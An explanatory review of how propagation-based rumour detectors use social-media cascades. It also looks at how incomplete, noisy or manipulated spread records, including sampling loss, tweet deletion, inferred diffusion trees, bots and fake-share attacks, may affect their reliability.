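# How reliable are rumour detectors when the record of a post's spread is incomplete, noisy or manipulated?

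## How rumour detectors read the spread of a post

Rumour detectors automatically sort social media posts by whether their claims are true. Some look only at the wording of a post. Propagation-based detectors also look at how the post spreads, including who shared it, who replied, what the replies said, and which reply answered which. People tend to argue more heatedly with a false story than with a true one, and the accounts that share it often have similar tastes, so the spread can hold evidence that the wording lacks. Researchers at first chose the features by hand and fed them to standard statistical classifiers. Neural networks that learn their own features have since largely replaced this approach, and *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) describes detectors built on the structure of spread as the mainstream of the field.

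All of these detectors need a record of how a post spread. That record comes from a platform that deletes posts, limits access and has users with reasons to manipulate the spread. How much a flawed record affects a detector's verdict depends on what information the detector takes from it.

### Rumours, labels and cascades

Sattarov and Choi (2025), in *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks*, define a rumour as a story that circulates widely but is unverified or of uncertain origin, so a rumour may well turn out to be true. But they formally define the task as finding a function that maps each item to 0 for a rumour or 1 for true information, which leaves no label for a true rumour. The field has not fully settled how to treat true rumours, and datasets use different labels. Some use four (non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour). Others use two, either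 rumour and non-rumour or, for news stories that a fact-checker has rated, fake and real.

The record of one post's spread is called a cascade. Suppose an account posts that a bridge has collapsed. Ann replies to ask where, Bob replies that it is terrible, and Cal shares the post with his followers. Dee then answers Ann with a link to a traffic camera showing the bridge still standing. These five posts form a propagation tree. The source post is the root, the posts by Ann, Bob and Cal branch from it, and Dee's reply branches from Ann's. A computer stores the tree as a square table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever one post responds to another.

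A user-post graph has users on one side and posts on the other, with a link wherever a user shared a post. It leaves out the order of the conversation but includes the other posts those users have shared. If Cal has also shared thirty stories that fact-checkers rated fake, the bridge story is two links away from each of them. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, built such a graph from Twitter shares of news stories that the site PolitiFact had checked. It had 276,277 users, 581 posts and just over a million links. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, list four designs, including one that links two news stories directly when the same people shared both.

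### What a graph neural network does with the record

Most propagation-based detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN starts with a list of numbers for each post or user, its features, and then repeatedly mixes each list with those of its neighbours. In the graph convolutional network, a common type, one round of mixing, or layer, has this formula:

H_k = σ( Â · H_(k−1) · W_(k−1) )

H_(k−1) is the previous layer's output, a table with one row of features per post. Â is the table of links between posts, with a link added from each post to itself and each entry scaled down according to how many links its two posts have. The entry for linked posts i and j is 1/√(d_i·d_j), where d_i and d_j are their numbers of links, counting self-links. W_(k−1) holds the weights the network learns in training, and σ is a simple function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero.

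The bridge cascade shows how this works when each post has a single feature, 1 if it disputes the claim and 0 if it does not, and the learned weight is 1. Only Dee's reply starts with a 1. After one layer, with links treated as running both ways, Ann's value is 1/√(3·2), or about 0.41, and the source post's is still 0. After two layers, the source's value is about 0.12, so Dee's objection has reached it through Ann, but much weakened. Two layers carry information at most two steps. Because each result is a weighted sum over a post's neighbours, anyone who can add neighbours can change it.

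Adding layers until the whole conversation reaches the source fails because real trees are so flat. Cui and Jia (2026), in *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer*, found that between 59% and 78% of replies in six collections attach directly to the source post. Two layers are therefore enough for most replies to mix with most other replies. More mixing makes the rows hard to tell apart, an effect known as over-smoothing. In their tests, accuracy peaked at two layers on two Twitter collections and at three on two collections from the Chinese platform Weibo, then fell.

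### Two older detectors that remain the yardstick

Bian, Xiao and colleagues introduced Bi-GCN in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020). They describe it as the first use of graph convolution to detect rumours. It runs two networks, each with two layers, over the same tree. In the top-down network, each post's row is updated only with information from the post it answers, so after two layers Dee's row holds some information from both Ann's question and the original claim. In the bottom-up network the links are reversed, so the source's row receives information from Ann, Bob and Cal in the first layer and from Dee, through Ann, in the second. Bian and colleagues meant the top-down network to capture how a claim travels along a chain and the bottom-up network to capture how widely it disperses.

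At each layer, Bi-GCN also adds a copy of the source post's features from the previous layer to every row, so that even a distant reply's row includes information about the claim it concerns. It then averages the rows within each network, joins the two averages and passes them to a classifier that gives a probability for each label. The starting features are weights for 5,000 words. In every training round, the method deletes a random fifth of the links so that the network does not memorise particular trees, which also exposes it to some incomplete trees. In the paper's comparisons, using both directions worked better than using either one alone, and removing the copied source features made every version worse.

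UPFD, published a year later, relies on the people who share a story more than on the replies to it. In *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people share what fits their existing beliefs, so a user's past posts should provide evidence about the story they are sharing. They collected the last 200 tweets of every account that had retweeted a news story, nearly 20 million tweets in total, and converted each account's tweets into one averaged list of numbers. These lists become the node features in a tree of sharers. A GNN combines the features of connected nodes, and the results are averaged over the tree to give one summary of the audience. A classifier then uses that summary together with the text of the story.

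The tree in UPFD is partly estimated, because Dou and colleagues used rules to infer who had passed the story to whom. They linked each account to the most recent earlier sharer it followed or, if it followed none, to the sharer with the most followers. If an account no longer existed, they replaced it with random tweets from other people who had shared the same story, because leaving it out would have broken the tree.

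Dou and colleagues removed every link from a version of UPFD that did not use the story's text. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6% on stories checked by PolitiFact, and from 95.5% to 93.9% on stories checked by GossipCop, a site that covered celebrity news. This detector relies mostly on information about who shared the story, so losing links can do it only modest harm, at least on these data. The test does not show the effect of false links, which add wrong information rather than just withholding some.

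Bi-GCN and UPFD are no longer close to the state of the art, but researchers still use both regularly. Zhu and colleagues tested attacks on Bi-GCN and three versions of UPFD in 2024, and Xia and Jia compared their 2026 detector with Bi-GCN.

### What newer detectors take from replies and shares

Much recent work tries to learn more from conversations than a GNN can by mixing information between neighbouring posts. Cui and Jia split each tree into conversation chains, each running from a direct reply down to the last answer beneath it. They tag each post with its chain and depth, then feed the sequence to a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, which can compare any post with any other. They first train the system on more than 200,000 unlabelled cascades from the relevant platform.

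Using a newer language model to represent the text of posts does not always make a rumour detector more accurate. In *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) supplied Bi-GCN with features from several language models. On one Twitter benchmark, it reached 87.0% accuracy with LLaMA2, a model with seven billion parameters, and 88.0% with word2vec, a far older and simpler method. They attribute this to language models being trained on long, tidy documents, which don't show how short posts answer each other. So they trained models further to predict, for a pair of posts, whether one is the source of the other's tree, whether both lie on one branch, and whether one directly answers the other. For Dee's reply and the bridge post, the answers are yes, yes and no. The extra training raised the accuracy of existing detectors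 by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (Tao, Wang and Jiang, 2026) uses a language model to add links to the graph of a post's spread. For every reply, the model reads the chain of posts from the source down to that reply and estimates the probability that the source is a rumour. Replies whose chains score above a threshold are linked to an extra node that stands for "is a rumour", and a GNN then predicts whether the source post should be linked to that node too. With basic prompts and no graph, DeepSeek-V3 recognised only 16% to 42% of the rumours in five news events, while Qwen-Plus recognised 87% to 94% but wrongly flagged most of the ordinary posts. Combined with Bi-GCN on the same events, the scheme raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.2%. Even that gain may overstate the scheme's benefit, because the events include the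 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text written long after it was known which stories were false.

Xia and Jia's RumorGuard addresses noise by scoring how informative each post in a tree is and weighting the post accordingly before it forms a summary. In one false rumour they examined, three replies that exposed the falsehood scored highest, above the source post. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on Truth Social, describes current detection as increasingly reliant on conversation structure, variety of stance, language-model reasoning and platform metadata.

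These designs are vulnerable when the record is poor. One lost or misplaced reply changes every chain that runs through it, so a detector that reads whole chains receives the wrong text. A detector that relies on a few revealing replies loses that evidence if they are missing from the record.

### The benchmarks, and why their names mislead

Nearly all the evidence comes from six collections, and several of them exist in more than one version.

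| Benchmark | Source | Cascades or posts | Labels | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Twitter, English | 1,490 | non-rumour, true, false, unverified | 223 in Bian and colleagues; 31 in Cui and colleagues |
| Twitter16 | Twitter, English | 818 | the same four | 251 in Bian and colleagues; 26 in Cui and colleagues |
| PHEME | Twitter, English, breaking news | 6,425 in Cui and colleagues; 5,802 in the five-event version of Tao and colleagues | the same four, or rumour and non-rumour | 15 |
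| Weibo | Weibo, Chinese | 4,664 | two | about 800 |
| PolitiFact | Twitter shares of checked news | 314 in Dou and colleagues; 581 in Wang and colleagues | fake, real | 131 in the smaller version |
| GossipCop | Twitter shares of checked news | 5,464 in Dou and colleagues; 10,333 in Wang and colleagues | fake, real | 58 in the smaller version |

Both versions of PolitiFact come from FakeNewsNet, but a success rate on 581 posts in a user-post graph and an accuracy on 314 separate trees measure different things. The reported sizes of Twitter15 cascades probably differ because Bian and colleagues count retweets as well as replies. This difference matters for any test that deletes part of a cascade. Deleting half the posts still leaves a detector plenty of data in a cascade of 223 posts, but perhaps not in a cascade of 31.

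PolitiFact is also very small. Dou and colleagues tested on 70% of it, about 220 stories, so UPFD's 1.5-point lead over the next-best system is roughly three stories in each run. The version without the story's text scored 85.6% with its links in place, one point higher than the 84.6% they report for the full system.

Published scores for a single method vary just as much. Bian and colleagues reported 96.1% for Bi-GCN on Weibo and 88.6% on Twitter15, but Xia and Jia got 89.6% and 83.7% when they reran it. The original figures are higher than RumorGuard's 95.6% and 88.3%. RumorGuard may still be the better detector, since Xia and Jia used the same data splits for every method. A five-point difference between two papers therefore doesn't show which detector is better, and only comparisons within one paper can show how much a given kind of damage lowers accuracy.

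The labels in the Weibo dataset also call for some caution. The dataset has 2,351 posts that its curators did not mark as false. Bian and colleagues call these posts true rumours, while Tao and colleagues and Cui and Jia (2025) call them non-rumours. In *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection*, Cui and Jia found that 85% of them concern entertainment and everyday life, while two thirds of the false posts concern news. A classifier could therefore label many Weibo posts correctly by separating news from other topics.

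Cui and Jia's main criticism in that paper is that most benchmarks contain about as many false posts as others, whereas rumours are rare on a real platform. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both rumours and ordinary posts, and it checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are rumours. It catches 90 rumours and wrongly flags 990 ordinary posts, so only one flag in twelve is correct. A detector with 90% benchmark accuracy can perform this poorly even when the record of each post's spread is complete and accurate.

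### Missing data, accidental noise and deliberate shaping

The record of a post's spread can be flawed in three ways. It can be incomplete, with posts or links missing. It can be noisy, with posts or links that are wrong by accident. This noise can be structural (false or misattributed links) or semantic (irrelevant, garbled or misleading text). Finally, the record can be manipulated, when someone shapes the spread on purpose.

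All of these problems can affect the bridge cascade. In the clean record, Dee's objection reached the source post with a strength of 0.12. If the platform has deleted Dee's reply, the figure is 0. If the collector's software wrongly attaches her reply to the source instead of to Ann, the figure rises to 0.22, even though the text of the posts is unchanged. If the hoaxer has ten accounts reply approvingly to the source, the figure drops to 0.06, because the source now has more neighbours and the path through Ann counts for less.

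Real data mix these problems. UPFD's substitute tweets turned missing data into semantic noise, and its guessed links may have added structural noise. Missing data is also not always random. Cui and Jia (2025) found that of 500 rumours reported by Weibo users, only 84 still had their source post. It is still useful to distinguish accidental damage from manipulation, because an attacker looks for the ten replies that will change the detector's verdict, while ten stray replies will mostly have little effect.

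The usual terms for deliberate attacks come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). An evasion attack alters the data that a trained detector reads, while a poisoning attack alters the data that a detector learns from. In a social network, an evasion attack can later become a poisoning attack, because fake shares meant to fool the current detector may enter the training data if the platform retrains on its own records.

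NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues call their attack grey-box evasion because the attacker knows which type of GNN the platform uses but not its learned weights. The attacker can add shares through controlled accounts but cannot delete any. They also make the generous assumption that the attacker can see the entire user-post graph with its labels. Zhu and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attacker does not know what kind of graph the detector builds. Their attacker still sees the shares and posts, and trains stand-in detectors on them to work out which accounts to use.

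Almost every attack study gives an attack budget and an attack success rate. The budget is how many accounts, shares or comments the attacker may use; Zhu and colleagues allow as many fake shares as the post originally had sharers. The success rate is the proportion of target posts that the detector gets wrong after the attack. It often includes posts the detector already got wrong, so it can overstate the attack's effect. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Bi-GCN misjudged 21% of the fake PolitiFact stories before the attack. Adding shares from random accounts gave a success rate of 22%, only one percentage point above the original error rate.

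## Measurements of what recorded cascades leave out or distort

When Cal shares the bridge post, Twitter's data show him sharing it directly from the account that wrote it, even if he saw it because a friend had shared it. Twitter records every other share the same way, so its record of any cascade is a star, with the original poster in the middle and every sharer one step away. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, call recovering the real tree of who shared from whom the cascade inference problem. They note that Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads attribute shares in the same way, and that Facebook and Instagram release only the total size of a cascade.

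Replies cause far less trouble because each one is recorded with the post it answers, so a detector that uses reply trees works mostly with real links. UPFD uses trees of sharers, and Dou and colleagues had to guess the links in them. A user-post graph doesn't require this guess because it only has to include the fact that Cal shared the story. The versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16 that Bian and colleagues used probably have real links for replies and assigned links for retweets.

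Weibo is a partial exception because the text of a repost often includes the names of the people it passed through. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) describes a collection of 33,455 Weibo posts whose chains the researchers rebuilt from these names. If B reposts something D wrote, and the text names first C and then A, the path ran from D to A to C to B. A user who trims the text breaks the chain. Early Twitter researchers tried something similar with the "RT @name" that opened many retweets, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as mostly inaccurate.

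### Guessing who passed a post to whom

The usual remedy is time-inferred diffusion. For each sharer, researchers take the followed account that had most recently shared the post as the presumed source. UPFD and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, both use versions of this rule.

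Time-inferred diffusion assumes that people share only what reaches them through accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues think this is increasingly untenable, citing figures showing that at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow. The assumption should have suited Bluesky much better in 2023, because its default feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) examined 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from that period. In 62.3% of cases the user already followed the author, and in another 12.2% the user followed someone who had passed the post on. The remaining quarter or so of interactions had no visible route through a followed account. The share that actually arose outside followed accounts could be higher, since a user who follows the author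 may still have found the post by searching.

A cascade splits into fragments when the data show no route by which the post could have reached a sharer. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), a study of Ireland's abortion referendum, reconstructed cascades for 15,340 retweeted posts, each of which should have produced a single cascade. Its method starts a new cascade whenever it finds no plausible source for a share. Linking sharers through the network of who follows whom gave 57,430 cascades, nearly four per post, while linking them through the network of who mentions whom gave 24,983, fewer than two per post. The study's main conclusion, that political polarisation shaped how information spread, was the same with both networks.

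DeVerna and colleagues wanted to know how much such choices matter, so they built a method whose assumptions they could vary. Probabilistic Diffusion Inference (PDI) treats everyone who posted or shared earlier as a possible source for each new share. It gives candidate j this probability:

p_j = γ · F_j / ΣF + (1 − γ) · t_j^(−α) / Σt^(−α)

F_j is candidate j's number of followers, and t_j is the number of seconds between that candidate's post and the new share. The sums run over all candidates. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight followers get relative to recency, and a higher α favours recent posts more sharply.

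Suppose Eve now shares the bridge post. The original poster, with 3,000 followers, posted it 100 seconds earlier, and Cal, with 1,000 followers, shared it 10 seconds earlier. Based on followers alone, the original poster has a 75% chance of being Eve's source. Based on recency alone, with α at 2, Cal has a 99% chance. Cal's chance is 62% with γ at 0.5 but about 44% with γ at 0.75, which makes the original poster the likelier source. PDI draws a source at random according to these probabilities, so repeated runs give different trees.

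DeVerna and colleagues ran PDI with nine combinations of settings on 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week of the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. They ranked users by how many reshares each had prompted according to PDI, and compared this ranking with the one from the platform's star-shaped record. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the order were unchanged, was between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky and between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter. The two lists of the most influential 5% of Twitter users overlapped by only about 10%.

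Some of that gap follows from the design, because only original posters can have influence in a star, so any method that gives sharers some credit must reorder the list. The correlations measure how much the order depends on the choice of method. They aren't evidence that PDI's order is closer to the truth, and DeVerna and colleagues explicitly warn against considering PDI more accurate than time-inferred diffusion.

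Their next result matters more for rumour detection because it concerns individual cascades of fact-checked news. Vosoughi and colleagues had collected these cascades from Twitter to compare how true and false stories spread, and had rebuilt them with time-inferred diffusion. DeVerna and colleagues could use 40,839 of them. In 28,062 of these, at least two people had shared the post, which left something to infer. They used PDI to rebuild each of those 100 times under every setting.

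The overlap between two versions of a tree is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either. For cascades of about 100 posts or more, the average overlap between PDI's trees and the time-inferred ones was always below 0.2. Two trees of 100 links each with an overlap of 0.2 share 33 links, so they give different sources for two thirds of the sharers. When γ was 0.25, which puts most of the weight on recency, the overlap fell below 0.1. PDI's trees for the same cascade also differed widely from each other.

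PDI may overstate the uncertainty because it doesn't use data on who follows whom. A researcher with good follower lists from the time could rule out many of the candidates, at least on a platform where people mostly see posts from accounts they follow.

The rebuilt trees also differed in overall shape. Shape is commonly measured by structural virality, the average number of steps between two users in the tree. In a star of five users, the original poster is one step from each of the four sharers, and the six pairs of sharers are two steps apart, so the average is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10, or 1.6. In a chain of five, where each user passes the post to the next, four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart, so the average is 2.0. With 100 users, the averages are 1.98 for the star and 33.7 for the chain. A star's average stays below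 2 at any size, so anyone who takes the platform's record at face value will conclude that nothing spreads from person to person.

DeVerna and colleagues compared structural virality, depth and maximum breadth across ten ways of rebuilding the trees (the nine PDI settings and time-inferred diffusion). Of 135 comparisons, 122 showed a statistically significant difference. With this many cascades, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the direction of the changes is more informative. Giving recency more weight made the trees deeper, narrower and more structurally viral.

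A detector could cope with wrong links if the same rule built the trees for training and testing, because it can learn from whatever evidence the guessed links preserve. UPFD seems to have done so, since its text-free version became less accurate without its guessed links. The risk is greater when the rule changes. For example, a detector trained on time-inferred trees and then run on star-shaped cascades from a platform would receive cascades shaped unlike those in its training data, even if people were sharing exactly as before.

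### Posts that never reach the record

Missing posts are easier to measure than wrong links, because researchers can sometimes collect the full set and compare. Twitter used to offer a free stream of tweets that matched a list of keywords, but it sent no more than 50 tweets per second and dropped the rest. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, got around this limit by dividing the job among eight collectors. For two weeks in October 2019, the eight gathered tweets containing any of 25 words linked to cyberbullying, while a single collector tried to gather the same tweets. The eight collected 114 million tweets and the single collector 60 million, or about 53% as many. A half-hour check against Twitter's complete paid feed found almost nothing missing from the larger set.

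| Cyberbullying tweets | Eight collectors | One collector |
|---|---|---|
| Retweet cascades | 3,008,572 | 1,168,896 |
| Cascades with at least 50 retweets | 99,952 | 29,577 |
| Average retweets per cascade | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| Median gap between consecutive tweets in a cascade | 22.9 seconds | 105.7 seconds |

Cascades fared much worse than single tweets. A cascade is lost entirely if its source tweet is missing, and this happened to most of them. Only 17% of cascades kept every retweet, and these were very small. None of the 99,952 cascades with at least 50 retweets remained complete. This is expected because, if each tweet independently has a 53% chance of being recorded, the chance of recording all 50 is less than one in ten trillion.

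The single collector lost only about half of the tweets, but the median gap between tweets rose almost fivefold. Retweets tend to come in quick bursts separated by long pauses, and losing tweets from the bursts probably leaves mostly the pauses. A detector that uses timing would therefore treat a fast cascade as a slow one. PDI would also do worse, since it picks sources partly by how recently they posted.

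The share of tweets that got through also varied with time, from 41% to 78% depending on the hour and from 6% to 100% depending on the millisecond within each second. Wu and colleagues point out that someone with automated accounts could use this to time posts to appear in researchers' samples or stay out of them. Even so, the number of tweets per user in the sample was very close to what random loss would produce. Deleting posts at random therefore imitates this kind of sampling fairly well for a detector that only uses counts, but less well for one that relies on timing.

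### Posts that disappear later

Other posts are recorded but later become unavailable. Twitter let researchers publish the IDs of the tweets in a large collection but not the tweets themselves, so anyone reusing a collection had to download it again, without the tweets that were no longer available. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) downloaded again 30 collections that he had gathered live between 2012 and 2016. They cover events such as the Boston Marathon bombing and the Charlie Hebdo attack, which also appears in PHEME. Of their 147 million tweets, 81.4% were still available in May 2016. Some of the older collections had lost more than 30%.

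Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, worked out how fast the losses happen. Once an hour for a day in March 2022, they collected every tweet sent within a single second, and then searched for the same tweets on each of the next ten days. After one day 6.1% had gone, and after ten days 10.8%. For longer periods they checked archived tweet IDs going back five years. About 84% of tweets were still there after a month, and from then on this curve fitted the data well:

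share remaining = 0.40 · e^(−0.0017 · days) + 0.46

Pfeffer and colleagues found that 67% of tweets were still available after one year, 49% after four and 48% after five. The loss at four years is much heavier than Zubiaga found in collections of that age. The two studies cover different years, and Zubiaga's tweets concerned major events, while Pfeffer and colleagues drew theirs from a random sample of all tweets. So no single rate of decay applies to old benchmarks.

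Either rate understates the damage to cascades of shares, because losing one source post can also remove thousands of shares. When Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account, his tweets and every retweet of them disappeared from the archive. Source posts that users report as rumours seem especially likely to disappear, since Cui and Jia could find few of them still on Weibo. Pfeffer and colleagues similarly warn that moderators have already removed much online abuse, so what is left may reveal more about the moderation than about the abuse.

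Zubiaga's findings on the tweets that survive are more encouraging for text-based detectors. He found no statistically significant difference between the words in the original collections and those in the tweets he could download again. That alone is weak evidence that there is no difference, but he also compared the surviving tweets with random samples of the originals, and the words matched almost perfectly. The set of users matched less well, with a similarity of 0.76 for the 2012 collections, where 1 is a perfect match.

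The profile data attached to surviving tweets had also changed. By 2016, 99.5% of surviving tweets from 2012 came with a different follower count, and the average increase was nearly 8,000. Pfeffer and colleagues explain that Twitter looked up the author's profile at the time of download, regardless of the tweet's age. This undermines attempts to rebuild old cascades from follower data. When UPFD links a sharer to the earlier sharer with the most followers, it may choose an account that became popular only afterwards.

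Do, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning*, used a standard Twitter benchmark of 992 events, half of them rumours. By the time they downloaded it, about 13.8% of the tweets and one entire event were no longer available. Their detector uses the text of the posts and the identity of the users hour by hour. It reached 80.6% accuracy on the remaining data.

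Do and colleagues had no complete copy of the Twitter data on which to run the same detector, so it is impossible to tell how much the missing tweets lowered its score. They could retrieve every post in the Weibo benchmark, where their detector scored 96.8%, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of missing posts. They also took the scores of six rival methods from earlier papers, which may have used more complete versions of the Twitter data.

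### What researchers can collect in 2026

Bluesky's public stream delivers posts, reposts, likes and follows to anyone who connects. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses two weeks of this stream, recorded in April 2026, with data on 1.67 million users after filtering. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) uses the 2,000 most reposted English-language posts from January to mid-April, retrieved through Bluesky's API along with their repost traces and the network of who follows whom.

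Sharing the data afterwards is harder. Bluesky's terms do not authorise third parties to redistribute the stream in bulk, so *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* provides instructions for repeating the collection rather than the data. A team that collected the same fortnight's posts a few years later would presumably get only what users had not deleted, much as Zubiaga did with Twitter.

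Some researchers can still collect data from X on a large scale. For *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) used X's programming interface to gather 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026. Their data cover only cascades that X classified as Japanese and that drew at least 1,000 reactions. That minimum is several times the average cascade size in most rumour benchmarks, so collections like this one are of little use for studying how small rumours spread.

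### Bots, trolls and posts designed to vanish

Some accounts distort the record on purpose. Cinelli and colleagues looked for them in 11 million tweets about the 2019 UK general election. They compared accounts by the tweets each had retweeted, giving less weight to popular tweets that anyone might pass on, and labelled the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated. They then rebuilt the cascades of 49,331 tweets that at least one coordinated account had retweeted but someone else had written.

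On average, the coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than others, were closer to the source and drew in slightly more users. Adding more of them eventually stopped helping. Links between coordinated and ordinary accounts never made up more than about half of a cascade's links, however many coordinated accounts there were.

The finding about speed is the most reliable because it depends only on timestamps. Position in the tree is less certain because it depends on inferred links. An account that retweets early has few earlier sharers who could be its source, so almost any method will place it near the root. Cinelli and colleagues note that activists and fan groups also act together, so coordination does not prove deceit. They also selected tweets by election topic, not by whether they were true. Still, a detector receives the early shares first, so a group that reliably shares early has a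 larger effect on the data from a young cascade than its size would suggest.

The evidence about who the manipulators were is firmer for the 2016 US presidential election, because Twitter identified accounts linked to foreign states. In *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?*, Salamanos, Iordanou and colleagues (2020) found 822 of these accounts in 152 million tweets that they had collected live in the seven weeks before the vote. The accounts were linked to Iran, Russia, Venezuela and, in one case, Bangladesh.

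One troll account ranked among the 100 users with the most influence on the spread of links, and four ranked among the top 1,000. Of the tweets with at least 100 retweeters, 423 came from trolls and 45,986 from other users. But the average troll was tens of times more influential than the average ordinary user, where "ordinary" means only that Twitter had not listed the account as a troll. Twitter had since suspended 23% of the supposedly ordinary accounts at the top of the ranking. The influence scores also depend on inferred cascades and on a follower network estimated from replies, mentions and retweets.

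Salamanos and Iordanou could study these tweets only because they had saved them before Twitter deleted them. Someone who downloaded the same collection later would have found far less manipulation in it. Rumour benchmarks that researchers downloaded again years afterwards must also contain far less manipulation than a detector would have faced at the time, because the platform had since removed the worst accounts.

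Some account operators delete the evidence of their own manipulation. Toya and colleagues describe earlier research on this behaviour on Twitter. Torres-Lugo and colleagues examined more than a billion deletions and found accounts that deleted posts to get round the daily posting limit, as well as coordinated networks that repeatedly liked and unliked the same post. Elmas and colleagues documented bots that posted together to create a fake trend and then deleted everything at once. A live collection will contain the bots' posts, but one that starts a day later may show a topic that became popular for no visible reason.

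Toya and colleagues studied a trick on X in which a user undoes a repost and then reposts the same post, which puts it back in front of followers. This occurred in only 0.2% of all user-post pairs. Of the 357,044 accounts that had reposted something three or more times, 8,685 did so for at least 100 different posts each, and those 8,685 accounted for 88% of such cases. One account reposted the same post more than 4,000 times. In 7,723 cascades, more than 90% of the reposts were repeats.

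A raw log lists each repeat share by the same user as another share, so a detector that counts shares, or adds a node to the tree for each one, would treat one persistent user as many users. Whoever prepares the data can easily fix this by counting each user once, but they have to know to do it.

The repeats do not seem to bring in many new readers. Toya and colleagues matched cascades with early repeats to similar cascades in which an account with comparable reach had reposted only once, and found almost no difference in how many people had reacted after a week. The appearance of the cascades with repeats therefore no longer matched how far they had really spread.

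Most of this activity had nothing to do with rumours. Where groups of habitual accounts converged on the same post, 98% of the repeats promoted posts written only in Chinese characters, which on inspection were mostly commercial spam. Only 0.4% matched a list of political or election terms. About 151,000 political posts were repeated, but in four cases out of five a single account made the repeats, typically reposting a message for or against a party a few times. Toya and colleagues caution that these findings do not rule out coordinated political manipulation by other means.

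Researchers disagree about how much bots matter for misinformation. Cinelli and colleagues cite some work that finds bots play a significant part in spreading low-credibility content, and some that finds only a marginal one. They add that bots have become harder to identify, which makes any estimate of their share doubtful.

Language models could make such accounts cheaper to run and more convincing. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to use these models to manipulate how a story spreads, including machine-written comments, faked engagement, groups of AI agents that post and reply over many rounds, and hidden patterns planted in the cascades used to train detectors. The examples come from research in which the experimenters play the attacker, so they show what is feasible, but not how often it happens on real platforms.

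The operators of the real campaigns studied seem to have wanted attention, sales or political influence, and nothing in the studies suggests that they were trying to fool a propagation-based detector. But an attack on a detector would be hard for an outsider to recognise, because a fake share meant to change the detector's verdict looks the same as one meant to attract readers. A campaign meant only to attract readers can also mislead a detector by accident, if its early shares make a false story look like something ordinary people are passing around.

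### The lack of a true cascade to check against

Wu and colleagues could compare a damaged set of posts with a nearly complete one. Nobody has been able to do this for links, because no public collection contains the true path of each share. DeVerna and colleagues could therefore show that two methods disagree about a cascade, but not which is more accurate.

Platforms hold more data than they publish, but even their own data can leave doubt about who passed a post to whom. Researchers at Facebook have used click records to link a user to a friend if the user clicked on the friend's reshare and then shared the original post. They admitted that this fails when someone has clicked on several reshares. A later project with Facebook's owner, Meta, built about a billion trees by looking only at whose share button each user pressed. If a user shares the original post after clicking on a friend's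 reshare, this method links the user to the original poster and leaves the friend out. Which tree is correct depends on whether a link should mean the post someone first saw or the button they pressed.

Bluesky has begun to publish some of this information in a public data field called "via", according to Connected Places' *ATmosphere Report*, a newsletter about the network. When a user likes or reposts something that an account they follow has reposted, the field records that repost. It cannot capture cases where someone heard about a post elsewhere and then searched for it, or any earlier encounters with the same post. But researchers could use the field to check PDI and time-inferred diffusion against at least some recorded links, which was not possible with the Bluesky data that DeVerna and colleagues collected in March 2024.

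These studies don't show how much incomplete or distorted records affect rumour detectors. DeVerna, Wu, Zubiaga and Pfeffer and their colleagues measured trees, gaps and missing tweets without running a detector, and Do and colleagues ran theirs only on the incomplete data. A detector that relies mainly on the text of the replies can still reach the right verdict when a tree has lost two thirds of its correct links. To measure the effect of a given kind of damage, researchers have to take a reasonably complete set of cascades, damage a copy and run the same detector on both.

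## Studies that predict truth from the shape of spread alone

The harm that wrong or missing links do to a detector depends on how much evidence the links held about whether a post is true. No method can recover more of this evidence from a damaged tree of links than the intact tree contained. Several teams have tried to measure the evidence by hiding the text of the posts and testing how well a classifier does with the tree alone.

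Much of this work uses the data collected for *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The dataset contains about 126,000 retweet cascades from 2006 to 2017, all carrying claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. One rumour often has many cascades, because each person who posts the claim independently starts a new one.

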